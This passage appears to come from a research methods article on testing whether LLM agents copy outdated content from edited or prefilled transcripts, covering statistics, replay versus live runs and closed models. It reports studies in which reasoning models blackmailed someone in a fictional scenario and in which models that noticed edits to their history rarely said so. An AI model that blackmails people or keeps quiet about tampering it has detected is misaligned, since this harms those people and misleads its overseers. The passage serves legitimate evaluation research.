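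$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With 20 tasks, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7. If each cell used different tasks, the interval would widen from about 10 to about 18 points either way. Using the same tasks in every cell can narrow it, because differences between tasks partly cancel. Xu and colleagues calculated standard errors by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, keeping all of each task's models and conditions together.

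The statistical test has to match the experiment's design. Serval had planned to compare runs with and without a reminder as if they were independent, although both conditions used the same 20 sequences of records. The planned test gave a p-value of $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$, and the correct paired test gave $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The conclusion held under both tests because the reminder worked in every pair, but with a smaller effect, the choice of test might have changed the conclusion.

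### Histories that the model didn't write

An edited transcript may look unlike anything the model would have produced. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when someone else has written part of their side of a conversation. The researchers inserted text in which the model argued for a choice it didn't normally make, such as blockbuster games over indie games. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the type of insertion, and never wrongly flagged its own text.

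A model that notices an edit usually won't mention it. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue an edited conversation, the models almost never commented on the edit. Claude Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual choice without identifying the text as foreign. In a copying test, that return would look like reasoning because the agent would reject the planted value. Formatting can add to this problem. In transcripts of coding agents, software had left hidden tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written those messages.

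Edits to a model's reasoning can also have too little effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a fictional situation in which they could blackmail someone, then inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models changed the blackmail rate little. Sentences that the model itself had produced at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The researchers obtained these by generating many continuations and keeping those with the intended meaning.

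Handwritten histories can also change the result by including good practices that the agents copy. Xu and colleagues replaced the history of the agents' own earlier task with a handwritten one in which the agent checked what the service had stored. Success after the tool changed rose from 46 to 88 percent, because the agents copied the check as well as the old call. With a handwritten history that left out the check, success was still 58 percent.

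One solution is to change the tool instead of the text. In the main experiments by Xu and colleagues, each agent wrote a history using the old version of the service, and the researchers then switched to the new one, so the history was out of date but entirely the model's own. Editing tool results may also be safer than editing the model's turns, since the model didn't write those results, but the edited results still need the tool's usual format.

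### Replaying a transcript or letting the agent run on

In a replay, researchers fix the transcript up to one step and generate only the next action, usually many times. The original and edited transcripts then differ in one place, so a difference in the action must come from the edit. Replay also works well for interventions on attention heads, because an agent with ablated heads and an intact agent can start from the same text.

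An edit in the middle of a transcript can contradict what follows it. If researchers change the due date but leave the agent's later remark that the ticket is overdue, the old date still influences the next action through that remark. Macar and colleagues measured this kind of influence in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They gave the model a hint towards a wrong answer and saved the reasoning traces that never mentioned the hint. The more of this reasoning they added to the same question without the hint, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. Researchers should therefore end the replayed transcript before the agent has used the edited value, or regenerate everything after the edit.

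In a live run, the agent continues after the edit and receives new results. It may then correct itself, so a live run shows whether copying affects the outcome. In the study by Xu and colleagues, agents used the old format and then checked the stored result in 97 runs, and they corrected the error in 94 of them. These 94 runs would count as copying in a replay of the first call but as successes in a live run. Qwen2.5-7B also recovered on HotpotQA when only its early search results were misleading, scoring 39.1, close to its score with correct results throughout.

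In a live run, one different action changes every later observation, so if an edited agent calls `close` instead of `escalate`, its next ten steps may differ for reasons unrelated to copying. The length of a run can also distort counts. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes how tools work during a task and counts calls to commands that no longer work. When the benchmark added further difficulties, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer of these calls, but only because they gave up earlier.

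The two methods can also give similar results. Hu and Ramachandran first used prepared notes, then had a parent agent write an early conclusion and correct it after receiving more data. Given 32 copies of the outdated note, Qwen3-1.7B lost 38 points on the adding task when the notes were prepared and 43 when the parent wrote them. Only half of the parent agents of this model size had reached the outdated conclusion and then corrected it, and in those cases the loss was 26 points.

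### Closed models

Most of these tests also work on closed models, because their APIs usually let developers edit tool results and earlier messages. In *ScrambleToolBench*, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash made an average of 0.93 outdated calls per task after tools changed, compared with 3.67 for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. These figures measure how readily each agent gives up an old command, but they don't show whether copy heads cause the difference.

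Developers can't always edit a closed model's reasoning. When an interface didn't allow this, Wang and colleagues put imitation reasoning in the visible response, which they acknowledge isn't equivalent to the model's hidden reasoning. Tests that change only tool results avoid this problem.

Reading a model's internal states may add little to tests of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues asked a second model to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour of Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Three tools that describe internal states didn't improve its predictions. The researchers didn't let the second model intervene on Gemma or Qwen, though, so the result isn't evidence against ablation or patching.

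For a closed model, the best available evidence about heads is indirect. Researchers can give the same edited transcripts to a closed model and an open one, then ablate heads in the open one. If both models fail after the same edits and make the same wrong calls, they are more likely to share a mechanism, although different mechanisms can produce the same errors.
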